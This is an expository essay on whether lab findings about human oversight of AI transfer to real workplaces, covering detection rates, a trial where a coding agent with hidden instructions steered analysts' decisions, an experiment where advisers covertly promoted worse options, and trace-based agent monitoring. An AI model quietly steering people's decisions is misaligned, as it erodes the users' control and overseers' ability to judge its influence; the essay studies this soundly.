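# Whether single-session findings about human oversight of AI hold in real workplaces

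## What single-session studies of human oversight measure

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system's work and can correct or stop it. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan next to a program's diagnosis and a programmer who reviews code from an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, largely on its own. Law and company practice both rely on this kind of review. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise these articles in *Challenges of Human Oversight* as requiring that the overseer be able to intervene while the system is in use, and that the organisation using it give the job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Inside companies, time for review is already scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*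 (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff at that AI company would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

Much of the evidence on how well people oversee AI comes from single-session studies, experiments in which researchers observe each participant in one sitting, usually on one task. Whether the results also hold in real jobs is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times.

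### Reliance, errors and detection

In a hypothetical example, an AI system reads the amount due from each supplier's invoice, and a clerk checks the amounts before the company pays. The system misreads 10 of 200 invoices, so its error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong, is 5%. The clerk notices and corrects 7 of those 10, which is a detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, of 70%.

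Reliance is acting on an AI's output, whether or not one has checked it. The clerk relies on the system for every amount that goes through unchanged, including those the clerk compared carefully with the paper. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, as the clerk did with the three misread amounts. Rejecting output that is right is under-reliance, and it also costs money. Suppose the clerk misreads four smudged invoices and changes amounts that the system had read correctly. The company then makes 7 wrong payments, three that the clerk missed and four that the clerk introduced, instead of the 10 it would have made with no review.

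A reliance rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of oversight. The clerk accepted 189 of 200 amounts, or 94.5%. A careless colleague who changed 11 amounts at random would have the same rate, but would change only about 0.5 misread amounts on average and leave the company with about 20 wrong payments. To measure the quality of oversight, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong.

Under-reliance on AI gets less attention than over-reliance, but it occurs among experts. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with a diagnostic tool that outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overrode its high-confidence predictions.

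### What an overseer needs

A clerk with a poor detection rate may have had no chance of doing better. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions an overseer must meet. They derive these from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. To avert a harm, an overseer must have an action available that would avert it, know of that action, be able to carry it out and want to.

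Sterz and colleagues call the knowledge condition epistemic access. The clerk has to see the original invoice and know roughly how the system goes wrong and what a correction will do, but doesn't need perfect knowledge. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A correction box that has no effect on the payment software would be another example.

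Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and follow through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have all the screens and controls they need and still fail because the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The last condition, fitting intentions, concerns motive. A clerk who mostly wants to finish a pile of cases by noon does not meet it, however good the equipment.

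Each condition can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. They list 16 factors in the system's design, the person and the surroundings that should help or hinder oversight. A system's reliability can itself be a problem, because it is rational to attend to something else when the output is nearly always right. A long spell without bad consequences can also lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Time pressure reduces an overseer's knowledge, and an overseer who must also meet a target of their own may have a conflict of roles. The list is based on argument and earlier literature, so it can help researchers decide where to look for effects but doesn't estimate their size. Multitasking is mentioned only as a possible addition.

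### A trial of analysts' judgment calls

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published a randomised trial that shows what a good single-session study can do. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people who hand work to an agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment.

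According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account of the trial, all the participants could program in Python or R and had passed a test on the subject, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour.

The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of members had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or close it. It required the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. The analyst therefore had to settle four questions to produce an estimate. Each question had two defensible answers, and each answer could change the estimate by several percentage points.

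| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Change over time in enrolled farms against change in the others, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

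*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the design. A virtual coin flip for each analyst and each decision determined which option that analyst's agent would favour, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions gave the agent its side and told it to argue as well as the data honestly allowed, falsify nothing, and give way if the evidence was clearly against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

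On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent recommended, so without its influence they would have matched it 50% of the time, and any excess has to come from the agent. This baseline holds even when one option is far more popular than the other. Suppose (another invented figure) that 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent recommended. They would match the agent 80% of the time when it recommended yield per hectare and 20% of the time when it recommended costs, which averages to 50%.

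The 86% figure overstates the agent's influence because some of the agreement is due to chance. If *f* is the average share who follow the agent, the share choosing a given option differs between the two groups by *f* − (1 − *f*), or 2*f* − 1. With *f* at 0.86, this is 72 percentage points, the effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Provided no analyst picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the agent recommended, and agreed with it half the time by chance.

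The agent stated its side first on 77% of the decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade publication's report. Many analysts therefore probably had no view for it to overturn. In 38 cases, the analyst had already taken a position. Analysts switched in 60% of those cases where the agent then disagreed and in 6% where it agreed. One analyst had spent over 40 minutes reading the background and drafting a plan, but typed "Okay, let use you recomendation" after the agent objected to two parts of it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With 50 people, though, the study could have detected only a large difference between subgroups.

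Afterwards the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the other, without access to the conversation. In these explanations, 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They were asked for their reasons, not the source of those reasons, and someone who found an argument convincing might well give it as their own, so the omission does not necessarily indicate concealment or self-deception. Either way, a manager reading the explanations could not have told how much the agent had contributed.

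The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed extending. That difference is not statistically significant. But the analysts' estimates had already mostly determined their recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the choices between extending and closing, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

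KIberblick relays several limits that the researchers name. They had told the agent to take a side, and they tested only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the method but were new to the subject, whereas an agricultural economist might have arrived with firm views on yield per hectare. The first limit is less serious than it sounds, since an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Agents evidently lean anyway, though they may not argue as hard for a default as for an instructed position. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis that makes their results look best. The delay hardly matters with an effect of 72 points, though it would matter more for a borderline result.

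### Deference is not a missed error

Herdagdelen and colleagues measured deference, which here means letting the agent settle a question that was the analyst's to settle. This is not over-reliance as defined above, because over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and neither option was wrong on these decisions. The researchers state that work on over-reliance ordinarily presupposes a right answer and that they picked decisions without one.

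The counterpart in the accounts office would be a docking station that the rules let the clerk book as either furniture or computer equipment. If the system proposes computer equipment and the clerk agrees, the clerk has not missed an error. The detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the number present, so it cannot be calculated when there are none.

So the 86% does not imply that the same analysts would catch only 14% of an agent's mistakes. An analyst could accept a reasonable case for yield per hectare and still spot a line of code that counted some farms twice. Accepting the agent's choice may even be sensible when both answers are good, since arguing would take time without improving accuracy. But the habit of accepting may also let real errors through. Finding out would require planting errors, as researchers do when they hide silent defects in code.

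The trial comes closest to measuring oversight when it compares these analysts with 11 others who, according to 新智元, chose to work without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had used the agent found serious flaws in 6 of the 11 done without AI and 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. These results favour the agent only weakly, because the 11 analysts had selected themselves. They also do not show whether the sound analyses done with the agent were sound because it made no mistakes or because the analysts caught them.

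Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues that did have a right answer, because the researchers designed one option in each set of four to be the best. The 233 participants rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option raised the odds of preferring it roughly five- to eightfold. Following that advice was a mistake, so the shift in preference counts as over-reliance. However, the participants were making personal choices rather than reviewing an agent's work, so this experiment does not supply the analysts' missing detection rate either.

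### What the design controls

All these results depend on the researchers' control over the setting. Random assignment is the most valuable part of that control because it doesn't depend on people's workload, their experience or how often their agent is right. In an ordinary office, the people who follow an agent most closely might be the busiest, the least experienced, or the ones whose agent is most often right, and an observer could not easily separate these factors.

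Experimental control also lets researchers know the correct answer in advance, whereas in real care nobody learns how a patient would have fared on a different drug. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an online experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to different kinds of AI advice or to none, and the main outcome was how often they selected the optimal treatment. Because the best treatments were known, the researchers could also simulate how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the AI, and compare that with what the clinicians did.

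Single-session studies can also give every participant the same case. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals the same agent and the same data-science assessment, which a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often gave up some progress to scrutinise the agent's output. At work, the experts would probably have received harder assignments, which would have made their results harder to compare with those of the other participants. However, participants had to think aloud throughout, which may have made them more careful than usual.

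Researchers normally set the error rate too, because a realistic rate would require too many cases to measure detection precisely. If the accounts clerk's true detection rate is 70% and a session contains 10 misread invoices, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, assuming that each catch is independent of the others. Estimating the rate to within 10 points either way, at 95% confidence, takes about 80 misread invoices. At an error rate of 5%, the clerk would have to review 1,600 invoices to see that many. Raising the error rate to 40% reduces the number to 200, but the experiment then measures detection with a system too inaccurate for any company to keep using.

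Much else stays fixed because the session is short and artificial. A typical experiment gives participants causal power, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe, by letting them make a choice that counts. It asks for about an hour of attention, with nothing else competing for it. Motives are also simpler. The farming cooperative did not exist, so no board would ask a year later why a useful service had closed. Exposure is brief, which is why the review *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) records how many decisions each person makes in a trial. In Anthropic's trial each person made five, too few to show how an analyst would treat the same agent's fiftieth recommendation.

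## Comparing a study's conditions with those of a workplace

A manager who wants to apply a result like the one from Anthropic's trial needs to know how the office differs from the experiment and which differences could change the result. The comparison works best for a narrow group, such as the six people who check supplier invoices in one accounts department, because finance as a whole has no single error rate or deadline to compare.

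Eleven conditions are worth comparing. A paper's methods section and appendices usually describe the study's conditions. For the workplace, the people who do the checking are a better source than the written procedure.

| Condition | What to look up in the paper | What to ask in the workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of AI outputs that were wrong, and what participants knew about it | How often the output is wrong, how anyone knows, and how often staff think it is |
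| Stakes | What a missed error cost, and whom | Who loses what when an error gets through, and whether anyone can reverse it |
| Cost of checking | Time per case, time limits, sources to hand | How many minutes a proper check takes, and which records it requires |
| Whether checking is optional | Whether every case required a verdict | What share of outputs staff accept without opening them |
| Other tasks | Any other work during the session | What else the same person has to finish that day |
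| Interruptions | Whether anything broke into a case | How often staff leave a check half done |
| Feedback | Whether and when participants learned the right answer | How staff hear about an error they missed, and how much later |
| Length of use | Practice, number of cases, number of sessions | How many months staff have used the system, and what has changed in it since |
| Accountability | Whether participants had to justify their decisions, and to whom | Who answers for a missed error, and who answers for a late one |
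| Expertise | Knowledge of the subject and, separately, of the AI system | The same two things, for the people who actually do the reviewing |
| Awareness of being watched | Observers, recordings, thinking aloud | Which logs and audits staff know about |

If a paper doesn't report a condition, the comparison should record it as unknown. The reader then has to judge whether each difference would raise, lower or not change the detection rate, and what evidence supports that judgment.

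In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, found this ineffective and frustrating, and wanted a clearer understanding of their responsibilities. A manager should therefore find out whether staff think they are supposed to check everything before asking how well they do it. Targets matter too, because a workplace that measures quantity or speed may not accommodate a safeguard that slows people down, even if a controlled study can, as De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*.

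### A study of browser agents and a purchasing office

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent that operates a web browser. The agent, Magentic-UI, records its steps in a trace made up of text and screenshots. In the last of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm each judged eight finished answers to questions that required searching the web. They had the ordinary trace for four answers and, for the other four, a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

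Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display. They detected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) in both conditions, as calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of answer. The improvement came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. With the new display, they were also more confident when they missed an error, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

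Suppose a purchasing office wants to use these results. Its staff ask a similar agent for suppliers' prices and delivery terms, then place orders. Comparing the office's conditions with the study's shows which ones need attention.

The error rate is one difference, because someone who has just seen two wrong answers has a reason to check the next one carefully. The study also made checking compulsory by requiring a yes or no for every answer, whereas purchasing staff could copy a price into an order without opening the trace. If they opened one trace in three and caught 54% of the errors in those, they would catch only 18% of all errors.

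The time and effort spent on checking are harder to compare. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, with a timer that turned red, and took just under four on average. They could use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

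Participants in this final study had nothing else competing for their attention. The researchers' first study was closer to office work in that respect, because its 12 participants ran three tasks at once and could check as much or as little as they liked. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at a question about aquarium tickets ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed. Another saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." These figures show what people do when nobody requires a verdict, but they are not detection rates, since participants could change the task as they went along. Neither study measured the effect of leaving a check half done and returning to it.

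The remaining differences between the study and the office could make the office's detection rate higher or lower than 54%, although the optional checking makes lower more likely. The study's session lasted an hour, the stakes were imaginary and the published procedure mentions no feedback between answers. A researcher supervised the session, and participants had to write a reason for each verdict, which is a mild form of accountability. These conditions may have made them more careful than a buyer late on a Friday. On the other hand, participants knew about agents but had no special knowledge of the questions, while an experienced buyer would notice a price that was ten times too low. Participants also found the new display hard to learn, but a few weeks of use might solve that.

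### Existence, direction and size

Saying that a finding "holds" in the purchasing office can mean that the effect exists there at all, that it goes in the same direction, or that it is about the same size. According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), the political scientists Egami and Hartman make a related distinction, proposing separate methods for generalising an effect and for generalising only its sign. They also consider how the people, the context, the treatment and the outcome can change between studies.

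What the office needs to learn from a study depends on the decision it is making. To decide whether missed errors deserve any attention, it only needs to know that competent people miss them. To choose between two displays, it needs to know which one works better. To work out how many reviewers to hire, it needs to know how much better.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study supports some of these claims much better than others. Participants with the trace, the browser and several minutes per answer still missed 11 of 24 errors with each display, and there is little reason to expect purchasing staff to catch every error. The evidence on direction is weaker. Confidence in missed errors rose by 0.85 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. As for size, a detection rate based on 24 judgments has a standard error of about 10 percentage points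 even in the laboratory, and that assumes the judgments were independent.

### What laboratory results are good for

The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many artificial experiments are not meant to predict everyday life. They may instead test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Anthropic's trial does the latter. Fifty analysts with one synthetic dataset are enough to show that an agent can settle decisions its user was meant to make, whether or not the farming cooperative in the trial resembles a real employer.

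Mook also thought that artificiality could sometimes strengthen a generalisation. If people miss errors when half the answers are wrong and they have nothing else to do, they will presumably miss some when errors are rare and they have other work. This is a good argument as long as the important differences all make the real job harder. It is less convincing for the experienced buyer, whose knowledge of prices makes the job easier. Showing that people can miss errors also gives no estimate of how often they do.

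Other researchers have checked how well laboratory effects match those in the field. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared the two across topics such as aggression, leadership and memory, and found considerable agreement. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, made the same comparison with 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. With one extreme pair excluded, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.71, close to the 0.73 Anderson and colleagues found, but it varied a great deal by subfield.

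| Subfield | Pairs of effects | Correlation between laboratory and field |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial–organisational (behaviour at work) | 72 | 0.89 |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 |
| Education | 7 | 0.71 |
| Psychometrics, statistics and methods | 19 | 0.61 |
| Human experimental | 5 | 0.61 |
| Consumer | 7 | 0.59 |
| Social | 80 | 0.53 |
| Developmental | 3 | −0.82 |

Only 2 of 71 effects in industrial–organisational psychology changed sign between the laboratory and the field, compared with 21 of 80 in social psychology. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world*, concluded that the use of laboratory studies in workplace psychology was fairly sound.

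However, the correlation is a poor measure of how closely laboratory and field effects match in size. If every field effect were half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. Mitchell measured effects on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average was 0.17 in both settings. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a laboratory effect could easily differ from its field counterpart by as much as a typical effect. Across all subfields, 30 of 215 effects (14%) changed sign between the laboratory and the field.

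Small effects changed sign in 22.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% for medium effects and 2.6% for large ones. Some of these reversals may be noise, because a small error can change the sign of an estimate near zero. By Mitchell's cut-offs, the 72-point effect in Anthropic's trial is large, and its direction will probably hold in other settings. The new display's effect on accuracy in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study is small, and its direction is uncertain even for the people who took part.

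It is also unclear which row human oversight of AI belongs in. Industrial–organisational psychology seems natural, but the correlation there was 0.97 for studies of organisational behaviour and only 0.74 for studies of personnel evaluation and job performance, which are perhaps the closest to checking an agent's work. An experiment on attention might belong with human experimental psychology, which has only five pairs, too few to support any conclusion. Mitchell also compared averages over many studies, and a single experiment with 12 participants will be a poorer guide. I think the 0.89 suggests that good laboratory studies of oversight are worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how far to trust any one of them. Mitchell advised taking external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*.

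### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Some differences can be handled with arithmetic. Suppose that half the participants in an experiment are senior clerks, who catch 80% of errors, and half are junior clerks, who catch 50%. The overall detection rate is 65%. In the target office, only 20% of the clerks are senior. If each group does as well there as in the experiment, the office's rate will be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%, or 56%. (All these figures are invented.)

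Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general form of this calculation, which they call a transport formula. Applied to detection, it is:

rate in the workplace = Σ (rate for group *z* in the study) × (share of group *z* in the workplace)

Their example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. The formula weights the effect for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population. It is valid only if the effect at a given age is the same in both cities.

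That assumption can fail even when the groups look the same. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example that replaces age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the outcome. People with equal proficiency in the two cities may differ in age, and therefore in how they respond to the treatment. Similarly, if the job title "senior" means ten years of checking invoices at one firm and two at another, the 80% does not carry over. The treatment can also change the variable used for weighting. For example, the AI affects how long clerks spend on each invoice, so weights based on that time would have to reflect checking times with the AI in place, not those from before it arrived.

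Reweighting cannot help when the workplace changes how everyone behaves. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest rates that go into it, here 50% and 80%. If the target office is so busy that both senior and junior clerks catch only 40%, no mix of the two groups will produce that number. Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams in which arrows mark every process that may differ between two populations. When one of these arrows points directly at the outcome, the reweighting formula no longer applies, and researchers have to collect data on the outcome in the workplace.

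*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) provides some evidence that unmeasured differences between sites matter in practice. It reports that adjusting for the measured differences did not fully explain why the sites' results differed. The measured differences still helped to predict how large the unmeasured ones might be. Many known mismatches between a study and an office are therefore a reason to put a wider margin around the prediction, even after adjusting for all of them.

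A difference in error rates is simple to adjust for if people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. With the ordinary trace, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants caught 54% of wrong answers and accepted 92% of right ones. If those rates stayed the same but 2% of answers were wrong instead of 50%, overall accuracy would be 0.02 × 54% + 0.98 × 92%, or about 91%. However, research on visual search gives good reason to doubt that people would still catch 54% of errors if they hardly ever saw one.

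### When errors are rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. Participants missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of images, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have since found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards.

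Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

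Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. For example, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, and they had no patients waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap in miss rates, since if anything it should have been higher in the clinic, but interruptions or other work might explain part of it. The causes matter less to a manager than to a psychologist, because whatever they were, the miss rate in the laboratory session was less than half that of the same practice at work.

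False alarms tend to move in the opposite direction. The radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although this difference was not statistically significant. One explanation is that people who expect few targets demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. Either could happen to someone reviewing an accurate AI system, but reading an agent's answer differs from searching an image, so the 7% and 30% figures can't be assumed to hold there.

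The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. Feedback is therefore important to compare between a study and a workplace, because a reviewer who never hears about missed errors has little reason to expect any.

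In an invented example with 1,000 cases, 30% of the AI's outputs are wrong in the experiment and 2% are wrong in the workplace. The 30% matches a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Reviewers in the invented experiment miss 60% of the errors. In the workplace, they may still miss 60%, or they may miss 80% because errors are rare.

| | Experiment | Workplace, same miss rate | Workplace, higher miss rate |
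|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 8 | 4 |
| Errors that pass | 180 | 12 | 16 |
| Cases reviewed per error caught | About 8 | 125 | 250 |

Fewer errors pass in the workplace even if oversight is worse and reviewers miss a larger share of them. A manager who counted only complaints would see 16 instead of the 180 expected from the experiment, and might wrongly conclude that the reviewers were excellent, when they had caught only 4 of 20 errors. Nearly all the improvement would come from the better AI system. The count also leaves out how much damage each error does. If each error in the workplace did 12 times as much damage as one in the experiment, the 16 would do more harm than the 180.

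## Estimating how switching costs change the decision to check

When errors are rare, a reviewer makes many fruitless checks for each error caught, so the burden of each check matters a great deal. That burden is usually greater at work than in an experiment because of switching cost, which is the time and accuracy a person loses in leaving one task for another and returning to it. A participant in a single-session study already has the AI's output on the screen and nothing else to do. The accounts clerk may be halfway through a report for the auditors when the system finishes reading an invoice. To check the amount, the clerk has to stop writing and later work out where they left off.

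### What happens during a switch

The clerk first has to prepare for a different kind of task, which psychologists call reconfiguration. For an invoice, that means recalling what counts as an error and how to correct one. The clerk then has to work out the context of this particular invoice, such as what the company ordered and whether a refund is due. After the check, the clerk has to remember what the next sentence of the report was going to say in order to resume writing.

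Laboratory experiments measure reconfiguration by having people alternate between very simple tasks. *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues, describes one that Rogers and Monsell published in 1995. Each trial showed a letter and a digit side by side in one quarter of the screen. Participants judged whether the digit was odd or even when the pair was in the upper half, and whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant when it was in the lower half. The pair moved clockwise, so participants could see that the task would change on every second trial. They were still slower and made more errors just after a change than when they repeated a task.

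The cost also appears when people choose when to switch, so a clerk who checks invoices only at convenient moments does not avoid it. Time to prepare reduces the cost but does not eliminate it, according to the review *Task switching* (2003). *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching* cites an experiment in which switching added 78 milliseconds after a short preparation time and 53 after a longer one, delays too short to make anyone leave an invoice unchecked.

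Resuming a task takes longer. In Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton's memory-for-goals model, a suspended goal fades from memory while a person does something else, and they need cues to recall it. Altmann and Trafton interrupted 375 students more than 13,000 times during a computer game about deploying tanks, each time with a different task lasting 30 to 45 seconds. After each interruption, the students took about 15 seconds to return to full speed and lost four or five seconds in total. Giving them four extra seconds of warning reduced that loss by only about one second.

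In other laboratory work, *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found in three experiments that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) found the same with a puzzle that people solve by planning several moves ahead, and concluded that task-switching costs alone could not explain the delay. Monk and colleagues tested durations of up to a minute. A proper check of an invoice takes longer, and a half-written report is harder to hold in mind than a move in a puzzle, so the clerk probably loses more than a few seconds.

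### Attention left on the previous task

Switching tasks can also make the check itself worse. Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work*, argued that people have to stop thinking about one task before they can do the next one well. She calls the lingering thoughts about the first task "attention residue". Jarrett (2009), in *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work*, describes Leroy's two laboratory experiments, in which students did a word task and then assessed job applicants' CVs.

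In the first experiment, 84 students also had to pick out real words from strings of letters between the two tasks. Anyone unusually quick to recognise words from the first task was probably still thinking about it. Students who had finished the first task under time pressure showed less residue than those who had not finished or had finished without pressure. In the second experiment, with 78 students, those who had finished under time pressure also did better on the CVs. Leroy's explanation is that finishing under time pressure makes people feel the task is closed.

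When a clerk breaks off a report to check an AI's output, the check is the interrupting task. In *Tasks Interrupted*, Leroy and Theresa Glomb found that people did worse on the interrupting task when they expected to return to their unfinished work under time pressure. Their evidence came from a survey of 202 professionals and three laboratory studies, according to the University of Washington's *Task interrupted a plan for returning helps you move on* (2018).

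Two of the laboratory studies, with 66 and 44 students, tested a remedy. Before switching, some students wrote a short plan of where they had stopped and what remained to be done. Writing such a plan can take as little as a minute. These students then made better decisions about a set of CVs and remembered more of what they had read. Leroy and Glomb did not test whether the plan also helped people when they returned to the first task.

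### Interruptions in real offices

*No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) followed 24 managers, analysts and developers at a company that provided computing and accounting services to financial firms. A researcher sat with each person for about three days and timed every activity to the second. On average, people spent 11 minutes and 4 seconds on a piece of work before switching or being interrupted, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption.

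Participants resumed 77% of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. This is the time they spent away from the task, typically working on two other things, not the time a person needs to regain concentration. It varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 55 minutes. The evidence that resuming takes extra effort comes from what participants told the researchers. One said, "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing."

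The office workers found interruptions helpful when they concerned their current work, and complained about the ones that pulled them into something else. The same difference should apply to AI output. For a clerk writing a report, checking figures the system is preparing for that report requires little switching, while checking an invoice from an unrelated supplier requires much more.

None of this research gives a switching cost for a real check, because the laboratory tasks are too simple and the time away from a task in an office includes useful work. A manager can get a rough figure from computer logs. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 27 people's computers for two weeks and divided each interruption into preparing to leave, being away and resuming. They counted a task as resumed once a person had spent more than 15 seconds back in its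 application. The clerk may still be regaining concentration after reopening the report, so the manager would also need to measure how long the clerk took to start typing at the usual pace.

### Checking as a choice between costs

Switching costs matter for oversight if people consider how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argued that they do. Earlier experiments had found that people accepted wrong AI output just as often with an explanation as without one, and some researchers attributed this to fixed biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading the explanations had been as much work as doing the task.

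They tested this in five online studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The researchers could make checking harder by enlarging the maze, or easier by making the path clearer.

Without explanations, participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighted paths made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest, where finding the exit unaided took the most effort. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and did no better than a suggestion alone. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Participants also accepted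 fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

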